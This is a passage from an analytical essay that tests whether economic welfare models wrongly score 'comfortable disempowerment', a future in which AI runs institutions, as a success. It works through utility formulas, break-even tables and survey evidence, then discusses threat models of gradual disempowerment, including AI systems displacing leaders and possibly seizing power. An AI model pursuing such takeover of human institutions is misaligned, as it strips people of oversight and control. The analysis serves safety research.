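Suppose an analyst subtracts an arbitrary 0.5 units of utility for each year in which people cannot change their institutions. At a discount rate of 2%, a permanent loss of this size lowers the score by 25 units, to 316.7. The planner then prefers no AI, so leaving out this term is a crucial assumption in Solow's sense.

The result also depends on whether the term for control is added to the value of consumption or multiplies it. Jones and Klenow add leisure to the value of consumption in their main calculations, but they also try a function in which leisure multiplies it. Multiplication would let wealth make up for lost control. With γ = 2, flow utility is 7 − 1/c. If losing control doubles the 1/c part, which is equivalent to halving consumption, someone at today's consumption level loses a full unit a year, someone ten times as rich loses 0.1 units,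 and someone with unlimited wealth loses nothing. The scenario then scores 333.3, which is better than no AI but worse than a future that people steer. An analyst who thinks that powerlessness spoils the enjoyment of goods might choose this form, while one who thinks that it harms people whatever they own would subtract a fixed amount.

South Africa shows how much a measure without such a term can leave out. In 1994, South Africans of every race voted in a national election for the first time. Jones and Klenow estimate that welfare there grew by only 0.1% a year between 1980 and 2007. Consumption per person grew by about 1.3% a year, but life expectancy fell from 57 to 51 years, largely because of AIDS, and people worked more. The calculation doesn't include the end of apartheid, so the estimate would have been the same if apartheid had continued with the same consumption, working hours and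 deaths.

Jones and Klenow return to this gap in their conclusion, where they list political freedom with ill health, the natural environment, crime and people's concern for later generations. They call trying to account for such factors "even more ambitious, but conceivable". The online appendix to their 2016 *American Economic Review* paper, *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”*, discusses the paper's limitations at greater length. There they point to other economists' attempts to put a cost on crime and to value the natural environment, but they don't mention any such attempt for political freedom.

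### The constant ū is the same in every future

With γ = 2, ū is 7, a person's flow utility today is 6, and infinite consumption would add only 1. The scenario scores 341.7, which is 350 units from ū minus 8.3 because consumption is finite. Almost all of this future's value therefore comes from a constant that doesn't depend on what AI produces. Even with log utility, ū supplies 300 of the scenario's 550 units.

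Jones sets ū using the safety choices of Americans, who have friends, children and hobbies, but also votes, jobs and courts that can rule against the government. Much of ū would survive the loss of power, since people can enjoy friendships without a working parliament, but the model assumes that all of it would.

If the term for control is a fixed amount, subtracting 0.5 units for powerlessness is the same as lowering ū by 0.5. An analyst who does both counts the loss twice.

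Economists can take something out of ū and value it separately, as Jones and Klenow do with leisure. They infer its value from how much Americans aged 25 to 55 choose to work at their after-tax wages. By their figures, work lowers the utility of the average person of that age by about 0.84 units a year. Jones's AI models have no separate term for leisure, so its value stays inside ū, which reflects the hours that people work today.

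But people in comfortable disempowerment would probably work much less, as in the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In Jones and Klenow's function, stopping work without losing income is as good for a working-age person as multiplying their consumption by 2.3. Adjusting ū to fit the scenario could therefore raise or lower it. The function counts work only as a burden, so it would overstate the gain for people who enjoyed their jobs or got some influence from them.

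In principle, data could show how much of ū depends on having power. If ū were one unit lower for people without power, a year of life at today's US consumption would be worth 5 years of consumption to them instead of 6. They would then pay about a sixth less than equally rich people with power to avoid the same risk of death. That difference would be hard to detect, because it is smaller than the range of values for a life, $5.5 million to $7.5 million, recommended in a literature survey that Jones and Klenow cite.

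Comparisons between countries don't help much either. Jones and Klenow use a single utility function, with the same ū, for 13 countries that include the United States, China and Russia. With it, they value the remaining life of a 40-year-old at $5.86 million in the United States, about $200,000 in China and about $10,000 in Malawi. Differences in income account for most of these gaps and would make any effect of political power hard to see. Direct evidence from poor countries is also scarce. Jones and Klenow cite one study that used the value rural Kenyans place on clean water to estimate that they would pay between $769 and $3,006 to prevent a child's death. To isolate the value of power, economists would need similar evidence from people who have the same income but different political rights.

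The benefit of longer lives also depends on ū. Halving mortality raises the scenario's score from 341.7 to 458, and all of this increase comes from added years of life, each scored with the full ū. If powerlessness makes a year of life less valuable, the added years are worth less too.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, flow utility also has the same ceiling whether people or AI systems make the decisions. They don't infer this ceiling from behaviour.

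### Only death scores zero

Jones could have scored death at −6 and an average American life today at 0 without changing any of the planner's choices. The assumption that matters is that only very low consumption can make a living person as badly off as a dead one.

If the analyst drops this assumption and scores permanent disempowerment the same as death, the scenario's score falls from 341.7 to 0, and no curvature, discount rate or growth rate can make it a success again. This change has the largest effect but is the least informative, because the analyst has simply assumed the conclusion.

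The line these models draw between lives better and worse than death is not very reliable. With γ = 2, Jones's flow utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this means that huge numbers of people alive today would be better off dead. Jones fitted the function to Americans and doesn't claim this about the poor.

When Jones and Klenow tried curvatures of 1.5 and 2, the function would have ranked death above life in countries as poor as Malawi, so they added a small constant to everyone's consumption. Economists therefore sometimes change a utility function because it gives real lives an unbelievable score. Someone who finds 341.7 unbelievable for a world without political freedom could ask for a similar change. But people in Malawi plainly want to live, and the disempowered presumably would too, which counts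 against giving them a score of zero. A score between 0 and 341.7 is easier to defend than either.

An analyst who gives zero value to both extinction and disempowerment has to avoid counting extinction twice. Sienicki and Sienicki define the permanent loss of human agency as a broad event that can overlap with extinction, since extinction also ends human agency. If the chance of losing agency is 20%, and this includes a 5% chance of extinction, the total chance of an outcome worth zero is 20%, not the 25% that comes from adding the two figures.

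### One average person, supplied by a planner

In Jones's simpler model, a planner with log utility runs the AI until consumption is 55 times today's level. Suppose average consumption rises that much and γ is 2. A person who consumes the average amount then has a flow utility of 6.98, up from 6 today. But if 90% of people stay at today's level and the other 10% receive everything else, the rich consume 541 times today's average and have a utility just under 7, while everyone else remains at 6. Average utility is then 6.10, so the gain is only about a tenth of the gain calculated from average consumption.

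Jones and Klenow imagine someone who will live as a random person in a country and doesn't know whether they will be rich or poor. With γ = 2, that person would find the 55-fold rise in average consumption only as attractive as an 11% rise that everyone shared. If the 90% ended up 10% poorer than today, average utility would be no higher than it is now, however rich the others became.

This unequal world is still comfortable, since most people live as well as the average American does today, but it doesn't count as a success. If the 90% stay at today's level forever, the discounted score cannot exceed 305, even if the other 10% become infinitely rich tomorrow. The future without AI scores 325 because everyone's consumption grows at 2% a year. The AI future scores higher only if the 90%'s consumption grows by more than 1.6% a year. Only the distribution of consumption has changed from before,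 not the planner's values.

Inequality lowers the score much less if everyone's consumption grows in proportion. South Africa's distribution of consumption in 2007 was among the most unequal in the world. If a society with that distribution consumed 55 times today's US average per person, average utility would be 6.93, compared with 6.98 under perfect equality. The first example scores so much lower because most people receive none of the growth.

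Growiec and Prettner leave aversion to inequality out of their simulations, and they note that an AI might also differ from people in this preference.

A similar problem can arise with forecasts of economic growth if AI systems use much of the output themselves, as Kulveit and colleagues warn they might. Jones's formula needs the growth rate of consumption, but an analyst with a forecast of 10% GDP growth may enter that figure instead. If AI systems used so much of the output that people's consumption grew at only 3%, the scenario would score 330, which is better than no AI but worse than a future that people steer.

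Income can already overstate people's welfare in ordinary economies, though to a milder degree. In 2007, Singapore's income per person was 117% of the US level, but Jones and Klenow put its welfare at 57%, mainly because people in Singapore consumed only 43% of the country's income. Much of the rest went into investment, which can pay for consumption later. People would get no such return from computing centres that AI systems built for their own projects.

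The models also don't show how goods reach people. A planner compares the totals, and each person receives the consumption that the analyst has assumed. In the scenario, someone or something would have to set the basic income, collect the taxes that pay for it and protect people's shares in companies. People who thought the payments too low could not vote for higher ones. Consumption in Jones's formula grows at a fixed rate whoever is in charge, which assumes that such institutions would keep supplying people.

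An average also hides how differently people feel about control. Jones and Klenow list using the same preferences for everyone as a limitation, and note in their appendix that labour economists routinely let preferences vary. Someone who has never voted or joined anything might hardly notice the loss of power, while a judge or a union organiser might lose much of what they lived for.

### Which assumptions decide the result

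The table changes one assumption at a time in Jones's richer model. The starting values are γ = 2, an effective discount rate of 2%, 10% growth under AI rule and 2% growth without AI.

| What changes | Comfortable disempowerment | No AI | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 341.7 | 325.0 | Yes |
| Curvature of 1 | 550.0 | 350.0 | Yes |
| Curvature of 3 | 322.7 | 316.7 | Yes |
| Effective discount rate of 5% | 133.3 | 125.7 | Yes |
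| Growth of 3% under AI rule | 330.0 | 325.0 | Yes |
| Losing control costs 0.5 units a year, or ū is 0.5 lower | 316.7 | 325.0 | No |
| Permanent disempowerment scores the same as death | 0 | 325.0 | No |
| 90% of people stay at today's consumption | At most 305.0 | 325.0 | No |

Curvature, the discount rate and the growth rate determine only how large a success the scenario is. As long as people consume more under AI rule in every year, the scenario scores higher than a future without AI at any curvature and any discount rate that keeps the totals finite. Changing the growth rate could reverse this result only if growth fell below the rate without AI.

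The scenario counts as a success because utility has no term for control, ū stays the same when humans lose control, and only death or extreme poverty can bring a score down to zero. A large enough change to any one of these assumptions would make it a failure.

The assumptions of an average person and a planner instead hide versions of the scenario that would fail by the model's own standards. An analyst can find these versions by asking who receives the growth, without taking any view on the value of power.

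Economists mostly test their results by varying numbers such as curvature. Jones and Klenow recalculate theirs in about a dozen ways, with different curvatures, values of life and attitudes to work. The median gap between a country's welfare and its income stays between 30% and 45%, which is good evidence that the gap is real, but none of the variants includes political freedom. Jones's checks, like those of Growiec and Prettner, vary curvature, growth and the discount rate but not power, so they could hardly have changed the result that comfortable disempowerment is a success.

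Changing assumptions one at a time can miss how they combine. The curvature of the utility function never overturns the result by itself, but it matters a great deal once losing control lowers utility. If that loss is 0.5 units a year, the scenario is a failure when γ = 2. With log utility, it still scores 525, far above the 350 for no AI, because growing wealth eventually outweighs any fixed loss. Longer lives can also make the scenario a success. With γ = 2, the same loss and mortality at half its present rate, it scores about 425.

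### The case for leaving control out

Whether an assumption is crucial depends on the question. Solow's example is transport costs, which were negligible in David Ricardo's theory of trade but essential for Johann Heinrich von Thünen, who studied how farming varies with distance from a town. Jones asks how much risk of death faster growth is worth, and for that question he can reasonably leave out political control. The simplicity of his model also helps readers see that the planner becomes cautious because utility has a ceiling, and that longer lives matter so much because that ceiling doesn't apply to them. A model with separate terms for control, work and inequality would have made both results harder to find.

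Jones says that his models cannot provide an exact answer because it depends on "parameters that we cannot precisely quantify". In the conclusion, he describes the models as a way to study how the answer changes with how an economist sets up the problem. Adding a term for control would naturally extend that work.

This defence doesn't cover using Jones's formula to judge a future without human control. For that purpose, omitting control from the formula is as serious as omitting transport costs from von Thünen's model, because control is the main thing that future lacks.

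The theory allows a richer utility function. Jones and Klenow already include leisure and inequality, and they hope others will build on their measure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts an explicit value judgement in its welfare function. A parameter called λ determines whether the resources that AI systems consume without human verification have any value. This consumption is pure waste if λ is 0, but if λ is 1, AI systems count as humanity's legitimate successors, and even a collapse in human consumption can be acceptable if the AI systems gain enough from it.

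Setting λ to 1 would make comfortable disempowerment score even higher as a success, since the AI systems' own projects would count too. λ doesn't measure human control, so it wouldn't fill the gap in Jones's function. But it lets readers see which value judgement leads to which conclusion, and a parameter for control could do the same.

Choosing the number is harder because people have few ways to reveal how much they value control over institutions. Jones and Klenow mention a criticism of "mashup indices", which combine several measures of well-being with arbitrary weights. They avoid an arbitrary weight for leisure because people reveal its value when they decide how much to work. Political choices are harder to interpret. A single vote almost never decides an election, so the time and money that someone spends on politics are a poor measure of how much they value living in a society that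 can change its government. Migrants do choose between political systems, but they usually change their income, safety and language at the same time.

Leaving control out of a model has the same effect as giving it a value of zero, and the evidence supports zero no better than it supports 0.5. An economist might still prefer to leave it out until there is better evidence. That would be sensible if control were about the same in every future being compared, but here it differs completely between them.

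## Calculating how large a loss from powerlessness reverses the score

Comfortable disempowerment counts as a success only if losing control harms people little or not at all. Jones doesn't ask how large the harm would have to be to make it a failure. This section calculates that from his formulas, using his values for mortality, discounting and the value of life. The results don't appear in his paper.

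Let ω (omega) be the share of a future's welfare that people lose because they are powerless. If the scenario would score U(AI) without this loss, it scores (1 − ω) · U(AI) with it. It ties with a future without AI when

(1 − ω) · U(AI) = U(no AI)

which rearranges to

ω = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI)

The right-hand side is Jones's formula for the risk cutoff δ*, so

ω = δ*

Every risk cutoff that Jones published is therefore also the loss from powerlessness at which his planner breaks even. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the planner would adopt AI at an extinction risk of up to 4.9%, so it would accept comfortable disempowerment only if powerlessness destroyed less than 4.9% of welfare.

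The two numbers match because the planner cares only about expected welfare, so losing 4.9% of welfare for certain is as bad as a 4.9% chance of losing all of it. Readers can therefore judge the size of ω by considering a gamble for the residents of the powerless world. There is a 4.9% chance that everyone dies at once, and otherwise the residents regain control and keep everything else they have. A reader who would accept this gamble on their behalf thinks ω is above 4.9%, and one who would refuse thinks it is lower.

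### One case in full

The calculation takes four steps. This example uses γ = 2, a mortality rate of 1% in both futures, and an effective discount rate of 2%.

1. Take the two scores from Jones's formula: 325 for the future without AI, and 341.7 for the powerless world with 10% growth if control didn't matter.
2. Find the gap between them. It is 16.7 units, or 4.9% of 341.7, which is the break-even ω.
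3. Spread the gap over the years. A loss of L units a year forever lowers the score by L/0.02, so L is 16.7 × 0.02, or 0.33.
4. Convert the yearly loss into consumption. A person at today's average has a flow utility of 7 − 1, or 6. Cutting their consumption by a quarter lowers it to 7 − 1/0.75, or 5.67, which is a loss of 0.33.

The break-even loss is therefore worth 25% of today's consumption, or about $10,000 a year at Jones's figure of $40,000 per person. If the average American would give up more than that to keep humanity's power over its institutions, the planner prefers a future without AI.

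With a loss of 0.33 units a year, the planner scores the powerless world and the world without AI as equal, but large differences remain between generations. People in the powerless world start out worse off than they would have been without AI. Growth makes them better off from about year 6, but the world without AI slowly catches up, and from about year 54 they are permanently worse off. The totals are equal because discounting shrinks these later losses.

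The loss may also begin late, since Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence gradually. If the whole loss arrived only in year 30, it would have to be larger to cancel the same gains, at 0.61 units a year, or 38% of today's consumption. As a share of total welfare, it would still be 4.9%.

### How the break-even loss varies

For other curvatures, the last step uses a general formula. The share of today's consumption that is worth L units a year is

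1 − [1 + (γ − 1)L]^(−1/(γ − 1))

or 1 − e^(−L) with log utility. The table applies the whole procedure to several versions of the scenario.

| Powerless world | Compared with | γ | Break-even ω | Units lost per year | Share of today's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | No AI | 1 | 36.4% | 4.00 | 98% |
| 10% growth | No AI | 2 | 4.9% | 0.33 | 25% |
| 10% growth | No AI | 3 | 1.9% | 0.12 | 10% |
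| Infinite consumption | No AI | 2 | 7.1% | 0.50 | 33% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | No AI | 2 | 29.0% | 1.99 | 67% |
| 10% growth | People steer AI, 5% growth | 1 | 22.7% | 2.50 | 92% |
| 10% growth | People steer AI, 5% growth | 2 | 1.7% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 10% growth | People steer AI, 5% growth | 3 | 0.6% | 0.04 | 4% |

The first ω is slightly above Jones's 35% because he used a γ of 1.01 instead of exactly 1.

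The curvature that makes the planner cautious about extinction also makes its preference for comfortable disempowerment easy to reverse. When γ is 2, faster growth adds only 16.7 units to a score of 325, so the planner won't risk much for it, and a modest loss from powerlessness would cancel it. Anyone who cites Jones's low risk cutoffs to argue for caution about extinction therefore can't also cite his model as strong support for a rich but powerless future. With log utility the support is strong, since powerlessness would have to be as bad as losing 98% of today's consumption to reverse the preference. But an analyst who chooses log utility also has to accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in exchange for 10% growth.

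Many people might not give up a quarter of their consumption for institutions they rarely think about. Comparison with AI under human control is a stricter test for the powerless world, and it is more relevant wherever people could keep control by accepting slower growth. In that comparison, at γ = 2, a loss worth 11% of today's consumption is enough to make the powerless world the worse choice.

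Longer lives can greatly increase the loss from powerlessness needed to reverse the preference for comfortable disempowerment. If mortality halves only in the disempowered future, the break-even loss against a future without AI rises from 25% to 67% of today's consumption. But if mortality also halves in the future where people steer AI, the break-even loss against that future is about 9%, slightly less than the 11% in the table.

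Unlike the risk cutoffs, the consumption figures don't depend on the value of a year of life, as long as mortality is the same in both futures. The constant ū adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. If a year of life were worth 12 years of consumption instead of 6, the break-even ω at γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to 2.6%, but the loss would still be worth 25% of today's consumption. Growiec and Prettner's tolerated risk of 0.28% is also a break-even loss, worth 61% of today's consumption. The risk figure is so small because a year of life is worth so much in their model.

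A lower discount rate can raise or lower the break-even loss, depending on the utility function. If Jones's effective discount rate falls from 2% to 0.55% and mortality is unchanged, the break-even loss at γ = 2 drops from 25% to 14% of today's consumption, because the benefit of faster growth shrinks over time while the harm from losing control persists. With log utility, the benefit keeps growing, and the break-even loss rises to 14.5 units of utility a year, more than twice what an average American gets from a year of life today. The planner would impose that loss on people now for the sake of their very rich descendants.

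### When disempowerment is only a possibility

So far the choice has been between a world that is certainly powerless and one that isn't. In practice, developing AI might lead to either, or to extinction. With δ again standing for the probability of extinction, let π be the probability of comfortable disempowerment. In the remaining cases, people keep control. If consumption and mortality are the same with and without control, the expected score of adopting AI is

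(1 − δ − π) · U(AI) + π · (1 − ω) · U(AI)

Extinction adds nothing, because it scores zero. The expression simplifies to (1 − δ − ωπ) · U(AI), and the planner adopts AI only if this exceeds U(no AI). The condition is

δ + ωπ < δ*

Each percentage point of disempowerment risk lowers the extinction risk that the planner can accept by ω percentage points. Suppose that δ* is 4.9%, π is 30% and ω is 10%. The acceptable extinction risk then falls by 3 percentage points, to 1.9%. A planner facing a 3% chance of extinction would therefore reject AI, but would adopt it if powerlessness involved no loss.

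The next table gives the highest acceptable extinction risk for other values, with γ = 2 and 10% growth.

| ω | Same loss as a share of today's consumption | π = 10% | π = 30% | π = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 12% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 25% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 3.9% | 1.9% | none |
| 25% | 63% | 2.4% | none | none |

"None" means that the planner would reject AI even if it could not kill anyone. This happens once the chance of disempowerment passes about 49% if ω is 10%, or 4.9% if ω is 100%, which treats powerlessness as equivalent to death.

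Under this rule, if ω is 10%, lowering the probability of disempowerment by ten percentage points is worth as much as lowering the probability of extinction by one. Disempowerment could then deserve a large share of a safety budget if it is much more likely than extinction or much cheaper to prevent.

An analyst can use the rule without being confident about ω. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that powerlessness in a comfortable world does no harm at all, and a 20% chance that it destroys half the value of people's lives. Their expected ω is 10%. If disempowerment were certain, the planner would reject AI, even though the analyst thinks the loss of power is probably harmless. Some philosophers would object to averaging across moral views this way, and an analyst who agrees with them has to report a separate answer for each view.

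The rule becomes stricter if growth is slower when people keep control. Suppose again that π is 30% and ω is 10%, but consumption grows at 5% when people keep control and at 10% when they don't. The acceptable extinction risk falls from 1.9% to 0.7%. The short form of the rule no longer applies because the two futures in which people survive have different scores, so the analyst has to weight each score by the probability of that future and compare the sum with 325.

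### Errors in pricing lost control

Analysts can easily count the loss twice, because some estimates of existential risk already include disempowerment. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% probability of existential catastrophe, made up of 2% for extinction and 4% for comfortable disempowerment. If ω is 10%, the correct total is 2% plus a tenth of 4%, or 2.4%, which is below the 4.9% cutoff. An analyst who enters the whole 6% as δ and then adds 0.4% for disempowerment gets 6.4% and rejects AI.

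Double counting can also happen inside the success branch. In what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, markets might stop producing resource-intensive goods for people because AI-focused activities are more profitable. This would lower consumption, so it belongs in the consumption path. If powerless people also died younger, the extra deaths would belong in the mortality rate. ω should cover only what people would lose even if their consumption and lifespans were unaffected, and it should exclude any loss already deducted from ū.

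A percentage loss is also meaningful only if death scores zero. If an analyst scored death at −6 and an average American life today at 0, the future without AI would score 25 and the powerless world 41.7. The gap would still be 16.7 units, but it would be 40% of the higher score instead of 4.9%, and the analyst could not compare that 40% with a probability of extinction.

It is easy to make the same mistake with surveys of life satisfaction. If people's average answer on a scale from 0 to 10 fell from 7 to 6, the average would fall by a seventh, but that wouldn't make ω a seventh. Zero on such a scale usually stands for the worst possible life, which may be better or worse than being dead.

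ω can exceed 1, because death scores zero and a life can score less than that. This would happen if people were well fed but lived under a government so cruel that their lives were, on average, worse than death. At an ω of 1.5, a 2% chance of this future would use up 3 points of acceptable risk, more than a 2% chance of extinction would. Longer lives would then lower the score, because people would suffer for more years. In the mild version of the scenario, an ω above 1 seems very unlikely, and ω could even be negative if most people were glad not to deal with politics.

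Consumption equivalents hide the possibility of a life worse than death because they can never reach 100%. With γ = 2, losing six-sevenths of today's consumption, or about 86%, already makes life no better than death for an average American, and any larger loss makes it worse.

An analyst can also misread a consumption equivalent by forgetting how rich the person is. Suppose residents of the powerless world consume ten times as much as people do today and say they would give up half of that consumption to regain control. That sacrifice is worth only 0.1 units a year, less than a third of the break-even loss, even though 50% is twice the break-even level of 25%.

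### What evidence could put a number on the loss

The closest evidence comes from surveys that ask people to choose between whole societies, which avoids having to infer the value of political power from votes or donations. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) ran such an experiment in Brazil, France and the United States, reported in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*.

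In their newer discussion paper, *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026) surveyed people in eight countries. Each respondent saw eight pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both. The societies varied randomly in the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, safety, public health care, the basis of social mobility, and whether people chose the government in free elections. Dividing the effect of elections by the effect of income gives the raise that would make up for losing elections.

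According to the ratings, the average respondent in the United States or Mexico would need a raise about equal to the country's average income. In Argentina the figure is about twice the average income, while in China, India and Singapore it is 30% or less. (The paper's abstract puts the American figure higher, at twice the average income.)

Jones's formula converts these answers into units of well-being. With γ = 2, doubling an average American's consumption adds 0.5 units a year. If losing elections reduced well-being by that much and represented the whole loss of power, ω would be about 7%, above the break-even value of 4.9%, so the planner would prefer no AI. An average American who would settle for a 30% raise loses 0.23 units. That is about twice the loss needed to make the planner prefer AI under human control with 5% growth, but too little to make the planner prefer no AI. With log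 utility, even the doubling is worth 0.69 units, far below the break-even loss of 4.

The conversion is rough. Dividing one average effect by another treats each extra dollar as equally valuable, although the same experiment shows that people value extra income less as they get richer. The respondents also answered only hypothetical questions about elections and income.

In the same experiment, elections raised the appeal of a society by about the same amount whether respondents imagined a low or a high income. The extra income needed to make up for losing elections was larger at high incomes, but Adserà and colleagues attribute this to the falling value of extra money. The similar effect at both incomes favours subtracting a fixed amount for lost control rather than using a formula in which wealth shrinks the loss. However, the experiment covers only incomes up to about three times the national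 average, a level the powerless world passes in about 11 years.

People in different countries also value elections very differently. The respondent's country accounts for more than half of the explained variation in how much people value elections, compared with about a quarter for how much they value income and safety. A planner acting for all of humanity would have to average over these attitudes, and a figure for ω based only on Americans would probably be too high.

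A very different survey suggests that ω may be small. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) asked Americans recruited online to choose between small improvements, or small declines, in 126 aspects of life. Respondents valued family, financial security and health by far the most. Parents valued one point of their children's health, on a 100-point scale, as much as about 67 points of an average aspect. Respondents placed a modest value on trust in the nation's courts, and a point on a group of aspects concerning social trust was worth about a fifth as much as a point on an average aspect.

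But the changes in these questions were between one and eight points from people's current lives. A small improvement in the courts may be worth little to someone whose courts already work. The answers don't measure how much that person would give up to avoid losing the courts altogether. Benjamin and colleagues stress that what people want more of depends on what they already have.

Laboratory experiments come closer to isolating the value of control for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value the right to make a decision beyond what it helps them earn. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, replicated the result for individuals and found no overall difference when teams made the decisions. These results support an ω above zero, since they suggest that people can lose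 something when they lose control even if their material results stay the same. They are of little help in estimating the size of the loss, because a small team in a laboratory decides for itself, whereas a citizen shares power with millions of others.

None of these studies measures what people would give up to avoid a permanent, collective loss of power. In the election experiment, respondents could assume that a society without elections might hold them again one day, and that its people could still strike, protest or go to court. Humans also still ruled that society. People would probably give up more to avoid a loss of power that was permanent and left them without strikes, protests or courts, although someone who distrusts politicians might mind AI rule less than a dictatorship.

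A similar experiment could test these differences directly. Respondents would compare pairs of societies with the same incomes, safety, health care and lifespans, in which AI systems ran the main institutions. Voters could take those powers back in one society, but nobody ever could in the other. The raise people demanded to live in the second society would be a much better guide to ω than the price they put on elections.

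## Testing the assumption that the comfort lasts

All the scores so far assume that the comfort lasts, with consumption growing at 10% a year forever and nobody dying younger. But the people who benefit can no longer defend what they have. If they might lose it, even a planner who places no value on power should give the scenario a lower score.

### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the institutions need people to run. A firm has to offer wages that attract workers. A government that ruins its population loses taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture depends on people too, since a way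 of life that starved its followers would disappear with them.

AI that can do human work removes this dependence. People could still vote and shop, but a person without wages may have less to spend, and a government that doesn't need its citizens has less reason to listen to them. Institutions would follow whatever incentives remained, such as profit or military strength, and AI would help them do so more effectively. Trouble in one area would spread to others. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to lobby for favourable laws, and those laws would be popular if people had come to admire handing power to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people would eventually struggle to secure even basic necessities.

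On this account, people are comfortable because institutions once needed them, and only habit or goodwill keeps them comfortable after that need ends.

Rentier states, which live off oil or other natural resources instead of taxes, are the nearest existing comparison to comfortable disempowerment. Their governments depend less on citizens' work and often give citizens little say. But some have kept their citizens rich for decades, which supports the view that comfort can last without much power. The comparison is imperfect because these governments still need human officials, police officers and soldiers, who have families.

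### Whether owning the machines is enough

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response that describes itself as rough notes, accepts that people would stop earning wages but disputes that they would lose their economic power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied machines may push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%. The response predicts that wealth would become very concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own much capital, but concentrated human wealth is different from the disempowerment of everyone.

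In a reply to the notes, Kulveit points out that taxes and property rights both depend on a state that enforces them. Money collected in someone's name may also do little for that person. For example, Britain's tax office descends from bodies that have collected customs for the Crown since about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in the rates and could spend the revenue, but he no longer has either power. Another commenter, answering on Kulveit's behalf, adds that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

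The later part of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* proposes a way to depend less on yearly redistribution. The state would give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, which would provide a permanent income. But courts would still have to protect the investments, and people in comfortable disempowerment couldn't make them do so. Ownership is therefore a better reason to expect people to keep power than to expect them to stay rich after losing it.

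Both sides cite the decline of the aristocracy. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Commenting on Kulveit and colleagues' announcement, Matthew Barnett uses the same decline to argue that gradual, peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical perspective, since few people regret that aristocrats lost influence. Many aristocrats also remained comfortable. But they lived among people who still needed one another's work, and under laws that protected everyone, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if the whole population's work became unnecessary.

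### Whether anyone would still be in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives another reason to doubt that all humans would lose power. A few dozen people lead the dominant states and AI companies. If their AI systems are aligned, they can ask truthful, superintelligent advisers where their decisions are leading, and they are few enough to negotiate with each other. The author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite technically aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

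Kulveit answers that large institutions already control the people who nominally lead them. An AI system built for a government department would serve the department's interests, and the minister would approve its proposals much as the British king approves laws. A commenter objects that kings did not lose their power smoothly. Charles I was beheaded after a rebellion, and James II was overthrown. On that evidence, AI systems would have to seize power violently somewhere before rulers elsewhere gave it up peacefully. The history of monarchy supports Kulveit's claim that a ruler can keep the title and the palace without the power, but not the idea that the transition would be peaceful.

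Leaders might also give up power knowingly. One of the paper's co-authors imagines a person who accepts a century of wealth and influence in return for letting an AI take over their domain afterwards. Discounting makes this attractive. At a discount rate of 2% a year, everything after the first century carries only 13.5% of the total weight. Someone whose well-being would otherwise stay constant would therefore accept the bargain for a 16% improvement during that century. Each such bargain also puts pressure on rivals, who may need power now to have any later.

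The dispute over culture is similar. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that if people keep their money, human customers will decide which culture succeeds, even if AI systems produce most of it. It also suggests that people harmed by addictive content will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who flourish. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what customers want. He gives the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence American political debate on Twitter, and even Elon Musk's opinions, although their owners have almost no money. The example shows that wealth doesn't protect people from persuasion, but not that persuasion would make them give up their incomes.

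### An account in which growth never arrives

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a future in which human elites, not machines, abandon everyone else. The result is oligarchy rather than the disempowerment of humanity as a whole, but it depends on the same loss of mutual need. The paper also challenges the assumption that AI brings growth.

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, expects three developments to amplify the effects of AI. First, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and these companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics. They could then punish a country by cutting off its AI services. Second, elites who no longer need other people's labour have no reason to support public education or a basic income, and they withdraw from the rest of society. Third, people who can't compete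 with AI stop investing in difficult skills and have fewer successful people to learn from, so human productivity collapses. Carvalho finds the closest precedent in the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism.

He concludes that AI-driven growth may never take off and that GDP could shrink dramatically. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and accepts that AI might instead create great abundance. His evidence on human skills is also mixed. After the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players studied the machines' moves, and in 2023 a human beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses.

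A collapse in human productivity need not reduce total output if machines do the work better. But people could still receive less, and the score counts only what they receive. If consumption under AI rule stopped growing, then even if no disaster ever happened, comfortable disempowerment would score 300 in Jones's richer model with γ = 2, less than the 325 for a future without AI. With a 40% chance of such stagnation and a 60% chance of 10% growth, the expected score would be exactly 325, the same as without AI.

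### Whether people would act in time

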